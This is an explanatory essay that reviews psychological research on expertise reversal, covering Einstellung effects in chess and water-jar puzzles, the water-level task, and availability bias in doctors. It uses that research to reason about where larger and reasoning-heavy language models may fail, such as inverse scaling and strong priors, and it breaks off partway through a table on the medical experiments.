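# Human expertise reversal as a guide to where capable language models go wrong

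## What expertise reversal means and how it is compared with language models

Expertise usually improves performance, but psychologists have found situations in which it makes performance worse. "Expertise reversal" is a loose name for these situations. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position contained a famous five-move checkmate, the smothered mate, which young players learn early, and a less familiar mate in three. Only two of the masters found the shorter one. When the experimenters moved a single black bishop so that the famous mate no longer worked, every master who had missed the three-move mate found it. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) recall a player in such an experiment who exclaimed "No, it is impossible" on hearing that the short mate had been there all along.

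Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also trained on text in which some problems and answers appear far more often than others. Would a capable model miss the better answer in the same way, and would a more capable one miss it more often?

### The strict sense and the loose sense

*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) named the finding that teaching techniques that work very well with beginners can lose their benefit, or do harm, when learners already know the subject. A fully worked example saves a beginner from searching blindly for the method, but an advanced learner has to read the same steps and reconcile them with what they already know, which takes up attention.

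*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) uses "expertise" to mean fluency in one class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, a Chartered College summary for teachers, treats expertise as a relative position between low and high knowledge. This relative meaning makes the term easier to apply to language models, since a larger model also counts as the expert only relative to a smaller one.

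Kalyuga uses a stricter definition of "reversal", which requires guidance to lower advanced learners' scores (statisticians call this a disordinal interaction). If guidance raises beginners' test scores by ten points and advanced learners' scores by two, the benefit is smaller for advanced learners but has not reversed. The comparison is between advanced learners with and without guidance, and they may well outscore the beginners either way.

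In the loose sense, the expertise reversal effect is any failure that skill causes. Bilalić and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who named "increased rigidity" as one drawback of becoming an expert. Failures in this loose sense fall into three groups: entrenched methods, overreliance on priors and excess deliberation.

The chess masters had an entrenched method. In the Einstellung effect, or mental set, a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps the solver from finding a better one. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) traces this to attention. The first idea draws the player's eyes toward whatever fits it, even while he believes he is looking for alternatives.

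A prior is what a person or model expects before looking at the particular case. Overreliance on a prior means giving that expectation more weight than the evidence, as when a pharmacist who has filled the same prescription a thousand times reads the usual dose where the doctor wrote another. In excess deliberation, a skilled person who would have done well by acting at once does worse by thinking more, as a fast typist might when stopping to recall where each letter is.

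The distinction between methods and priors is blurry. A chess master who tries the smothered mate is using a method, but probably also expects it to suit that kind of position. The distinction may be even blurrier for a language model, which produces both its methods and its facts by predicting text.

### Crossover and cost to the expert

"Experts did worse" can describe two different results. In a crossover, a more skilled person or more capable model scores below a less skilled or less capable one on the same task. In a drop from baseline, a skilled person or capable model does worse than usual, but may still outperform others.

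The invented scores below show how much these can differ. The trap version of the task consists of trap questions, which resemble familiar questions but include a change that makes the familiar answer wrong or inferior.

| Solver | Plain version | Trap version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Weak | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The strong solver loses 35 points, a large drop, but still beats the weak solver by 20, so there is no crossover. For a crossover, the strong solver would have to lose more than 55 points (its original 45-point lead plus the 10 points the weak solver lost) and score below 40. The wider the gap in skill, the more the strong solver can lose without a crossover, so losses should be more common than crossovers.

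After a crossover, it makes sense to give this kind of question to the weaker solver. With these invented scores, that would be a mistake. It would be better to keep the strong solver and either change how the question is presented to it or check its answers.

The last column doesn't by itself show that skill makes a solver more vulnerable to the trap, even though the strong solver lost more than the weak one. The weak solver missed half of the plain questions, so it had fewer right answers to lose. It still lost ten points, which suggests that the trap version may simply be harder for everyone. A researcher has to rule that out before blaming skill.

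The chess experiment does this well because the three-move mate is present both before and after the bishop moves. However, the weaker players saw only the position without the famous mate, so the experiment cannot show a crossover, in which they would have beaten the masters on the original position.

### Two ways for a model to be more capable

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, the developers feed the model text whose continuation they already have and adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. They do this by reducing the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms,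 a token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a token given one in a hundred contributes 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

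Learning to predict text gives a model priors almost by definition. After the first half of a proverb, for example, the most likely continuation is the second half. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, point out that a model has two sources of information, its training text and its prompt, and that the prompt can contradict the training text. One of their tasks redefines π as 462 and asks a question that can be answered correctly only with the new value, but a model with a strong prior keeps using 3.14.

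McKenzie and colleagues call a model "larger" when its training used more computation, whether because it has more parameters or because it trained on more text. Scale, in this sense, is the amount of computation used in training. The models they compared used from about 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations in training, a hundred-thousandfold range. They warn that comparing different model families on this measure can mislead, because developers divide the computation differently between parameters and text.

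Scale was the main source of progress for about a decade. More recently, developers have also made large gains by letting models work longer on each question. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model that answers immediately says "sugar cube". A model that writes a chain of thought considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It rules out the pencil and the candle because neither has to be up high or drowned to be made or used, and answers "coffee bean".

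At first, users could get such text by asking a model to think step by step. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) counts OpenAI's o1 as the first and says the difference is in training, since earlier models mostly learned to predict the next word, while reasoning models go through further stages meant to teach reasoning. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on one question, which here mostly means the length of its reasoning.

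Scale and test-time compute can vary independently. Training fixes a model's scale, but test-time compute can change from one question to the next, so a small model can write ten pages of reasoning and a large one can reply with a single word. In human terms, scale is a little like years of study, and test-time compute is like minutes of thought. The analogy is rough, but it suggests that any counterpart to entrenched methods and strong priors should appear as models grow larger, and that excess deliberation should appear as their reasoning grows longer.

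Inverse scaling is the general term for a drop in task performance as scale or test-time compute rises. McKenzie and colleagues used the term for tasks on which models get worse as they get better at predicting text. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends it from model size to reasoning length.

Some experiments compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, which differs in training as well as in the length of its answers. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) could not switch off the reasoning in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so they used GPT-4o as the comparison without reasoning. Any gap between the two models might come from the chain of thought or from some other difference in how OpenAI built them.

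### What would count as a counterpart

A model's failure on a trap question counts as a counterpart to the chess masters' failure only if the tasks have the same structure, there is a suitable baseline, and there is reason to think that people and models fail for the same reason.

Keeping the structure means keeping the feature that causes people's mistakes. In the chess case, this requires one version with both a familiar answer that works and a better answer, and a second version without the familiar answer. Researchers can easily lose the structure when they turn a human task into text. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted thirteen psychological tasks for language models, including the n-back task, in which a person sees letters one at a time and has to remember them to judge whether the current letter matches the one, say, two places earlier. In the text version, the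 earlier letters stay in view and the model can look them up, so its score does not measure memory capacity.

The n-back task also shows why a baseline matters. It includes lures, which are letters that match an earlier letter at the wrong distance. Hou and colleagues found that both people and models wrongly answer "match" to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching letters. But the models also answered "match" to many of the ordinary letters, which people seldom do. The researchers conclude that the shared direction of the effect "does not establish a shared mechanism". Likewise, a model's score on trap questions means little without its score on the plain versions, and a claim that the model resembles people needs human scores on both.

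The cause is the hardest part to compare. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) revive a distinction that Zenon Pylyshyn drew four decades ago. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also reach those outputs by the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider strong equivalence too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a language model, and propose an intermediate one based on observable features of how each works through a problem.

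Predicting failures doesn't require meeting Pylyshyn's standard. The same condition only has to produce the error in both people and models, for example that the familiar answer appeared far more often in past experience. If it does, a change that prevents the error in people, such as moving the bishop, should also prevent it in the model, and researchers can test this.

Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to deliberation. They expect a human failure to carry over to models when it comes from the task combined with traits that people and models share. For example, words describe the fine detail of a face poorly, and a model that reasons in words probably has the same limit. Failures caused by forgetting should not carry over, because human working memory is small while a model can keep a very long text in its context. This approach gives predictions that can be proved wrong, which merely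 noting a resemblance between people and models does not.

Richardson and colleagues describe a model's chain of thought as at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation behind its answer, so reading it, though simpler, may not reveal the cause of an error.

### Kinds of study and what each can show

The evidence comes from eight kinds of study, four of them on people and four on models.

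| Kind of study | What researchers compare | What it can show in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory problems for experts | The same problem with and without a familiar solution | A cost and its likely cause; a crossover only if novices face the same problem |
| Studies of professionals | Cases that fit expectations and cases that break them | A cost in realistic work, usually with less control over the cause |
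| Experiments on thinking more | Skilled people who deliberate and skilled people who just act | A cost that comes from the thinking itself |
| Teaching experiments | Beginners and advanced learners, with and without guidance | Expertise reversal in the strict sense |
| Comparisons of model size | Smaller and larger models on the same questions | A crossover, but little about its cause |
| Trap questions for models | Plain and altered versions of a question | A cost for each model; a crossover if weaker models take the same test |
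| Experiments on reasoning length | One model reasoning briefly and at length | A cost that comes from longer reasoning, with the weights held fixed |
| Human tasks given to models | Known human failures and model results | Whether the human failure predicts the model's |

Borrowing a term from psychology doesn't establish which of these results a study has found. *MedEinst* (2026) uses the word "Einstellung" for a set of medical trap questions, which test whether a model gives up its first diagnosis when the case contains subtle evidence against it. The test can show that a model is less accurate when it keeps to its first diagnosis, but whether the cause resembles the chess players' is a separate question.

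In comparisons of model size, a faulty answer key can produce a false crossover. If someone swapped "true" and "false" throughout a quiz's answer key, better models would score worse. McKenzie and colleagues guarded against this by having people check a sample of the answers to each task. They also collected their tasks through a contest that offered prizes for inverse scaling, so the number of tasks they found can't be used to estimate how common it is.

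Task selection also matters when researchers test models on human tasks. Liu and colleagues chose six tasks on which thinking hurts people. If reasoning also hurts models on some of them, that supports the comparison with humans, but how strongly depends on how often reasoning hurts models on tasks where thinking doesn't hurt people.

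## Laboratory experiments in which experts miss a better solution

The chess experiments grew out of a puzzle about jars of water. In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins gave volunteers three imaginary jars of known size and asked them to measure out a target amount. They could fill and empty the jars as often as they liked, but they always had to fill a jar to the brim. In one problem, which Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, work through, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The answer is to fill the biggest jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar, and then pour off enough to fill the 3-unit jar twice:

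127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins's volunteers practised one method on five problems about measuring an amount with three jars. If the jars hold A, B and C units, the method is B − A − 2C. He then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. According to Bilalić and colleagues, more than 80% of the volunteers missed the shorter method.

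Missing the short method made little difference on these problems, because the long method also gave the right amount. It mattered more on problems that only the short method solves. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* reproduces one in which the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The long method leaves 42 units, while 28 − 3 gives 25. Of the volunteers who had practised the long method, 64% failed this kind of problem, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the practice problems. Some of the practised volunteers declared it impossible.

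This result is a crossover, in which people who practiced the long method do worse than people who did not. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice on the long method worsens performance, as expected if habit is the cause. However, solving five problems does not make someone an expert.

Most adults are expert readers, and this expertise slows them slightly when they solve anagrams. People take longer to find HEART in the letters EARTH than in the meaningless THREA. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, showed 60 students three letters in the middle of a screen and three more around them. The students had to make a five-letter word from all the middle letters and two of the outer ones. Correct answers took an average of 15.3 seconds when the middle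 letters spelled a word and 13.4 seconds when the same letters were scrambled. Familiarity also helped, since eye tracking showed that students needed less time to look at the middle letters when these formed a word. But they spent more time on each outer letter, perhaps because it is hard to fit new letters into something that already looks complete.

### Chess masters and the smothered mate

Pertti Saariluoma applied Luchins's design to chess in 1990. According to Bilalić and colleagues, he had 12 players solve four problems with the smothered mate, then showed them a position that also contained two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 missed both. After practising one of the shorter wins, the players used it when they saw the position again, but still missed the other. In another of his experiments, players chose the best solution 11% of the time when a more familiar one was available, while a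 matched group chose it 69% of the time after he moved a piece to rule out the familiar one.

Saariluoma asked his players to find checkmate as fast as possible, which discourages looking further, and few of them were very strong. Bilalić and colleagues gave their players unlimited time and asked for the shortest win. They also dropped the practice problems, because every strong player already knows the smothered mate.

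Both mates in their position begin with the same queen check. In the long one, White later sacrifices the queen to make a black rook block the king's last escape square, then mates with a knight on f7. In the short one, the queen goes straight to the edge of the king's shelter and mates on the next move. Moving Black's bishop to guard f7 rules out the long mate, which turns the original two-solution position into the one-solution position.

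Chess suits this kind of experiment because players have Elo ratings, which are numbers based on their results against each other. The scale has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Among the experts, only those who missed the short mate in the two-solution position went on to the other position.

| Rank | Mean rating | Standard deviations above average | Players | Found the short mate, two-solution | Found the short mate, one-solution |
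|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | More than 5 | 6 | 100% | Not shown |
| International Master | 2443 | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 2129 | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 2 | 8 | Not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 1 | 8 | Not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 0 | 8 | Not shown | 0% |

Bilalić and colleagues measured the size of the effect by asking how weak a player would have to be to do equally badly in a position without the famous mate. International Masters in the two-solution position (50% succeeded) did about as well as Class A players in the one-solution position (63%). Masters (18%) matched Class B players (13%), and Candidate Masters matched Class C players (both 0%). The two groups in each pair are three standard deviations apart, or 600 rating points. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated *D* points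 below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>) of the available points, or about 3% for a 600-point gap.

The match is rough because the groups were small. One more success or failure would move a Class A, B or C result by 12.5 percentage points, and two groups that both score zero could still differ in skill. A second experiment gives the figure better support. It used four other positions and asked for the best move, as in a real game. With the familiar move available, International Masters and Grandmasters together found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Without it, players three standard deviations below each of these groups found the best move 91%, 66% and 47% of the time, respectively.

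The familiar solution made the experts play much worse, but not worse than weaker players. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the two-solution position on some players below Candidate Master, and all of them missed the short mate. In the four later positions, a few of these weaker players found the best move, but far less often than the Candidate Masters did.

### How the strongest players escaped

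All the players, including the Grandmasters, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The Grandmasters found the shorter solution after a median of seven seconds. Players who missed it searched for eight or nine seconds before settling for the smothered mate, so they had not given up sooner. Bilalić and colleagues think the shorter solution's rarer pattern came to mind more easily for the Grandmasters, which several theories of memory could explain.

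The Grandmasters' six successes out of six probably overstate their ability a little. The researchers fitted a curve to all the experts' results and found that each drop of 100 rating points divided the odds of success by 3.67. On this curve, an average Grandmaster has a 64% chance of finding the short mate, an International Master 32%, a Master 12% and a Candidate Master 1%. If 64% is right, six Grandmasters would all succeed only about 7% of the time.

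In the second experiment, the strongest players saw the best move at once half the time, before the familiar one could interfere, while Candidate Masters did so only 9% of the time. The strongest players were also more likely to find the best move after missing it at first. In three of the positions, they did so on 11 of 12 occasions, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

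A third experiment tested 12 specialists in a particular opening, five of them Grandmasters. They knew a standard plan and also knew that it fails when a certain bishop stands on a certain square. The players then saw a position with the bishop on that square but with other pieces moved so that the plan worked again. Four Grandmasters found this solution, but the fifth and all seven lower-ranked players did not. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it, so this time a familiar reason to reject the right answer misled them.

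The difficulty of the problem matters as much as the player's rank. In an easier fifth position in the second experiment, every expert found the best move despite the familiar alternative. Fewer than half of the Class C players did, although all of them found it when the familiar move was unavailable. Players seem to be vulnerable when they can find the better solution, but only with some effort. A researcher who tested experts at only one level of difficulty could therefore conclude that they were immune or hopelessly rigid.

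Bilalić and colleagues conclude that people overcome inflexibility by gaining more expertise. Their results show less fixation at higher ranks, and they cite a study of bushfire fighters in which one senior expert solved a problem that had confused the others. But the chess experiments compared different people at different ranks. Grandmasters may have been more flexible thinkers to begin with, and only a study that followed players as they improved could separate that from the effect of training.

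Strong players also underestimated how many others would fall into the trap. The researchers showed both mates to 12 experts with an average rating of 2231 and asked what percentage of players at each rank would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. "You'll have to find a harder problem than this," one of them said. Their guesses for the second experiment were closer but still too high. They guessed 73% for Candidate Masters, and the true figure was 35%. The short mate looks obvious once someone has seen it, so intuition is a poor guide to how hard a trap question is.

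### Where the players looked

Players who missed the short mate said they had searched for one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (*Why good thoughts block better ones*, 2008) tested this by tracking players' eye movements. They gave one group of Candidate Masters the two-solution position and another the one-solution position. As before, everyone in the first group missed the short mate and everyone in the second found it.

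Some squares matter only for the smothered mate, such as f7, where the knight lands. Others matter only for the short mate, such as h7, where the queen can give mate. The researchers measured how long the players looked at each set. In the two-solution position, the players kept looking at the smothered-mate squares throughout their supposed search and spent little time on the others. In the one-solution position, they looked at both sets about equally at first, then concentrated on the short-mate squares shortly before announcing the answer.

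Bilalić and colleagues add that this bias reinforces itself, because the pieces that draw the player's eyes also make the familiar pattern seem right. The bias may even persist after the familiar solution is removed. Experts who had not seen the two-solution position solved the one-solution position in 37 seconds on average, but a comparable group took 78 seconds after struggling with the two-solution position, even though the two boards were almost identical.

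However, looking at a square is not the same as thinking about a particular move. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without ratings). In each of the four test positions, one corner of the board seemed to offer a familiar checkmate, but Black's pieces prevented it and the best move was elsewhere. The experts first looked at that corner after 0.4 seconds on average, and the novices after 0.7 seconds.

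In one position the tempting move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. These players kept looking at the corner throughout, while the nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked at it less. Those nine still glanced back repeatedly, and some explained afterwards that they were working out how their move would affect the pieces there. Total looking time can therefore overstate how stuck a player is, so Sheridan and Reingold recommend also counting separate visits to an area.

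Experts and novices tied only on the tempting move. The experts chose better moves overall, and those who chose the tempting move were less mistaken about what it achieved. Four of the eight novices believed they had found checkmate, compared with two of the eight experts. Most of the other experts thought, correctly, that the move improved White's position.

In the other three positions, the tempting move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices didn't either. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players keep looking when they see that a move turns out badly, but have no such prompt when it is good enough. This explanation only partly fits Luchins's water-jar experiments, because many of his volunteers did not find another method even when the old one plainly failed.

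The chess evidence for this limit is also weaker than it looks. Only one position had a good tempting move, and it always came before the three in which the tempting move was a blunder, so the players may have grown more suspicious. One position in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment is evidence against the limit. The familiar move there loses by force, yet only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move, while half of the average players found it once the familiar move was removed. A losing move probably still misleads players who can't see that it loses.

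### Bridge, beer glasses and baseball

Writers who argue that expertise makes people rigid often cite three studies from outside chess. In the first, from 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had people play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only how the game looked, and others altered its underlying structure. Bilalić and colleagues report that the structural changes disrupted experts more than novices, while the changes to its appearance gave novices more trouble. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices did.

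Hecht and Proffitt (1995), in *The Price of Expertise*, showed 120 people in Munich a drawing of a glass tilted by 50 degrees and asked them to draw the surface of the water inside. The surface of still water is always horizontal, but many adults draw it tilted with the glass. The participants included 20 bartenders and 20 Oktoberfest waitresses, who carried up to five one-litre mugs in each hand. Of the bartenders and waitresses, 32.5% drew the line within five degrees of horizontal, compared with 52.5% of a comparison group of bus drivers and housewives.

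Hecht and Proffitt argued that people who carry drinks for a living learn to avoid spills by watching the liquid's surface relative to the rim of the glass. Judging a line against a tilted object makes the true horizontal seem to tilt the same way. Among the waitresses, errors grew with years of experience, which fits this explanation. But nearly all of the gap between the groups came from the men. Fifteen of 20 bus drivers answered correctly, compared with eight of 20 bartenders, while among the women five waitresses and six housewives did.

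Two later studies did not reproduce the finding. Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues (1997), in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, repeated the study in North America with tighter controls and found that bartenders and waiting staff were more accurate than other workers. Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, ran a preregistered study with 407 participants, again in Germany. After exclusions, 59% of the servers and bartenders were right, compared with 51% of people without such experience, and the two groups' average errors were almost the same.

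Tenney and colleagues had trouble recruiting bus drivers, so their group without experience consisted of 17 bus drivers and 153 students. The result is therefore a weak test of the original contrast between bartenders and bus drivers. It still counts against the original claim, because students had done well on this task in 1995 and should have made the servers look worse by comparison.

The third study, Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998), used word puzzles in which the solver sees three words and must find a fourth that goes with each. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but a baseball fan is likely to think first of home plate. Across three experiments, Wiley compared people who knew a lot about baseball with people who knew little. The knowledgeable group did worse on puzzles that baseball knowledge made misleading, which is a crossover. Wiley and Jolly (2003),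 in *When two heads are better than one expert*, later found that knowledgeable solvers benefited from working on such puzzles in pairs.

Bilalić and colleagues object that all three studies test experts outside their own skill. Bridge with new rules is a different game, carrying beer is a different skill from judging angles, and knowing baseball doesn't make someone an expert at word puzzles. The objection is fair, but the studies still show that knowledge can interfere with tasks where it doesn't apply. This is a weaker claim than saying that experts become rigid at what they do best.

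| Experiment | How the more experienced did against the less experienced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luchins, water jars | Worse after practising the long method | Crossover |
| Bilalić and colleagues, chess | Better, despite a large loss | Cost to the expert |
| Sheridan and Reingold, chess | Equally likely to choose the good but inferior move, better overall | Probably a cost, though there was no version without the familiar move |
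| Frensch and Sternberg, bridge | Better, but more disrupted by structural changes | Cost to the expert |
| Hecht and Proffitt, water levels | Worse in 1995, better in 1997, about the same in 2026 | Crossover that failed to replicate |
| Wiley, word puzzles | Worse on puzzles that baseball knowledge made misleading | Crossover |

In the two remaining crossovers, expertise or practice gave no initial advantage on the task. Knowing baseball doesn't generally help with word puzzles, and practice didn't help Luchins's volunteers with a problem that needed a different method. A chess master, however, starts so far ahead of an average player that the master stays ahead even after a loss equivalent to three standard deviations. If the same holds for language models, crossovers should be easiest to find on questions where the larger model's extra knowledge doesn't help.

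### Cognitive entrenchment

In 2010 the management scholar Erik Dane named the supposed rigidity of experts "cognitive entrenchment". *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* defines it as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas. A schema is organised knowledge of a subject, including facts, concepts and the links between them. An expert's schemas are larger and more densely linked than a beginner's, so changing one part may mean changing many others.

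In Dane's account, entrenchment depends on an expert's working environment and focus of attention as well as on expertise, so experts need not become rigid. Someone who keeps meeting new situations at work, or who regularly attends to things outside the field, should stay more flexible than an equally skilled colleague with a fixed routine.

The chess results are evidence against a simple trade-off between skill and flexibility, since the most skilled players were the least fixated. They are weaker evidence against Dane's view, because chess players constantly meet new positions. Bilalić and colleagues concede that chess may for this reason be a poor test of whether experts are rigid. They reply that skilled typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and that expert table-tennis players can adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. But these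 are examples of correcting a movement, not of giving up a familiar method for a better one.

Some of the evidence behind the idea has weakened since 2010. Tenney and colleagues list Dane's article among those that cite the Munich water-level study without mentioning that the 1997 study found the opposite. Newer evidence is suggestive at best. Trinh (2019) proposed in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* that pressure to perform makes experts less flexible, and that humility and a desire to learn can counteract this, but tested the proposal on only a small sample.

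European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* describes a 2016 study which found that company boards with many experts were more likely to harm a company's chances of success. John Almandoz, one of the researchers, suggested cognitive entrenchment as an explanation. He may be right, but the result could also arise because board members defer to one another or because struggling companies recruit experts in the hope of a rescue. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how directors think as well as how their companies perform.

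## Studies of professionals misled by what they expect

Professionals learn what to expect from past cases, and these expectations usually help them. A doctor who assumes a cough comes from a cold will be right far more often than one who starts with the rarest explanation. An expectation is a fault only when it outweighs evidence that should have changed the answer.

Suppose a patient's symptoms fit two diseases, and 99 patients with these symptoms have the common disease for every one who has the rare disease. The doctor then gets a test result that is 20 times as likely in the rare disease as in the common one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with evidence, the doctor should divide the 99 to 1 odds by 20. That leaves odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of the common disease, so the doctor should keep that diagnosis. If the result were 500 times as likely in the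 rare disease, the odds would be about 5 to 1 in favour of the rare disease (500 ÷ 99), and the doctor should change the diagnosis.

A doctor who gives evidence only the square root of its proper weight would count the 500-to-1 result as about 22 to 1. The common disease would still seem more than four times as likely (99 ÷ 22), so the doctor would make the wrong diagnosis. This doctor would switch only for evidence stronger than 9,801 to 1 (99 squared), when anything above 99 to 1 should be enough. Overreliance on a prior means underweighting evidence in this way. Keeping the common diagnosis after the 20-to-1 result isn't overreliance, even though about one in six such patients will have the rare disease.

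Those patients make real errors hard to interpret. Of every 119 patients with the 20-to-1 result, 99 have the common disease and 20 have the rare one. A doctor who weighs the evidence perfectly still misdiagnoses all 20 patients with the rare disease. Someone who later reads only those 20 files will see that the doctor expected the common disease and set aside a test result pointing to the rare one, and may well call it bias.

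### Doctors who have just seen a similar case

Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing what doctors expect and then giving them cases with known answers. Mamede and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. The residents first judged the diagnoses in six written cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed the four look-alike cases again, this time reviewing the findings in a structured way.

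The researchers were looking for availability bias, which means judging something likely because it comes to mind easily. The table shows the average scores out of 4.

| Residents | Look-alike cases | Other cases | Look-alike cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alike cases and gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often as they did without the reminder (1.44 times against 0.72). The first-year residents did better on the look-alikes and outscored the second-years on them. That would be a crossover, but each group had only 18 doctors and the margins of error overlap.

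Health Imaging quotes the researchers' explanation that doctors rely more on quick, non-analytical reasoning as they gain experience. The experiment is weak evidence for that claim, because the "seasoned" doctors in the news headline *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* were only a year further into their training.

Reflection recovered about three quarters of what the second-year residents had lost. But it also helped the first-years, who had shown no bias, so part of the gain may come from taking a second look. The residents did not reconsider the other four cases, which would have helped to show whether it did. The review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes a study of dengue fever in which reflection failed to correct some of the errors.

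Later attempts to produce the bias have had mixed results. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease and 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they hadn't read about. But *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) used the 2010 procedure with 117 residents and found no significant bias.

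### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

A doctor might treat 500-to-1 evidence as 22 to 1 because they are focused on a diagnosis they already favour, or because they never learned how strong the evidence is. Both causes lead to the same wrong diagnosis, and researchers have argued for years about which is more common.

Many medical teachers blame medical errors largely on faulty thinking, not on lack of knowledge. Ginsburg (2025) tells trainee doctors this in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*. One source of this view is a review of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals, which attributed only about 3% of them to missing knowledge.

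Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, question that figure. In one of the 100 cases, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient whose raised white-cell count was stable and associated with a bone-marrow disorder. The reviewers classed this as giving a finding too much weight. But the doctor may not have known that the marrow disorder could look like this, and the records don't show whether missing knowledge caused the error.

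Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, argue that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The paper's co-authors include Mamede, who led the 2010 experiment. They accept that experimenters can induce availability bias, but object that nobody has established how much such biases contribute to errors in practice.

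A reply, *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), maintains that substantial evidence supports the role of bias. It also concedes that doctors rarely document the steps of their reasoning and may not be aware of them, which weakens any count of biases based on patients' files.

Two experiments have measured or changed knowledge directly. In the first, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues repeated the look-alike procedure with 62 residents and then tested their knowledge of the diseases. For each disease, the residents saw 24 findings one at a time and had two seconds to decide whether each belonged to that disease. The researchers scored them on the findings that best separate the disease from its look-alikes, and split them into two equal groups.

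After seeing a misleading case, the less knowledgeable residents gave the wrong, familiar diagnosis an average of 0.97 times out of four, and the more knowledgeable residents did so 0.35 times. Both groups spent about 79 seconds on each of these cases, so the more knowledgeable residents did not do better by thinking for longer.

More knowledgeable residents may have differed in other ways too, so the second experiment randomly assigned which diseases residents studied. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) gave 91 residents in Brazil a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents compared rival diagnoses, listed the findings that separate them, and checked their lists against experts' lists. A week later they saw a misleading case of one kind and then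 diagnosed new cases of both kinds.

| Diseases in the new cases | Accuracy after a misleading case of that kind | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Kind the residents had studied | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kind they had not studied | 0.24 | 0.36 |

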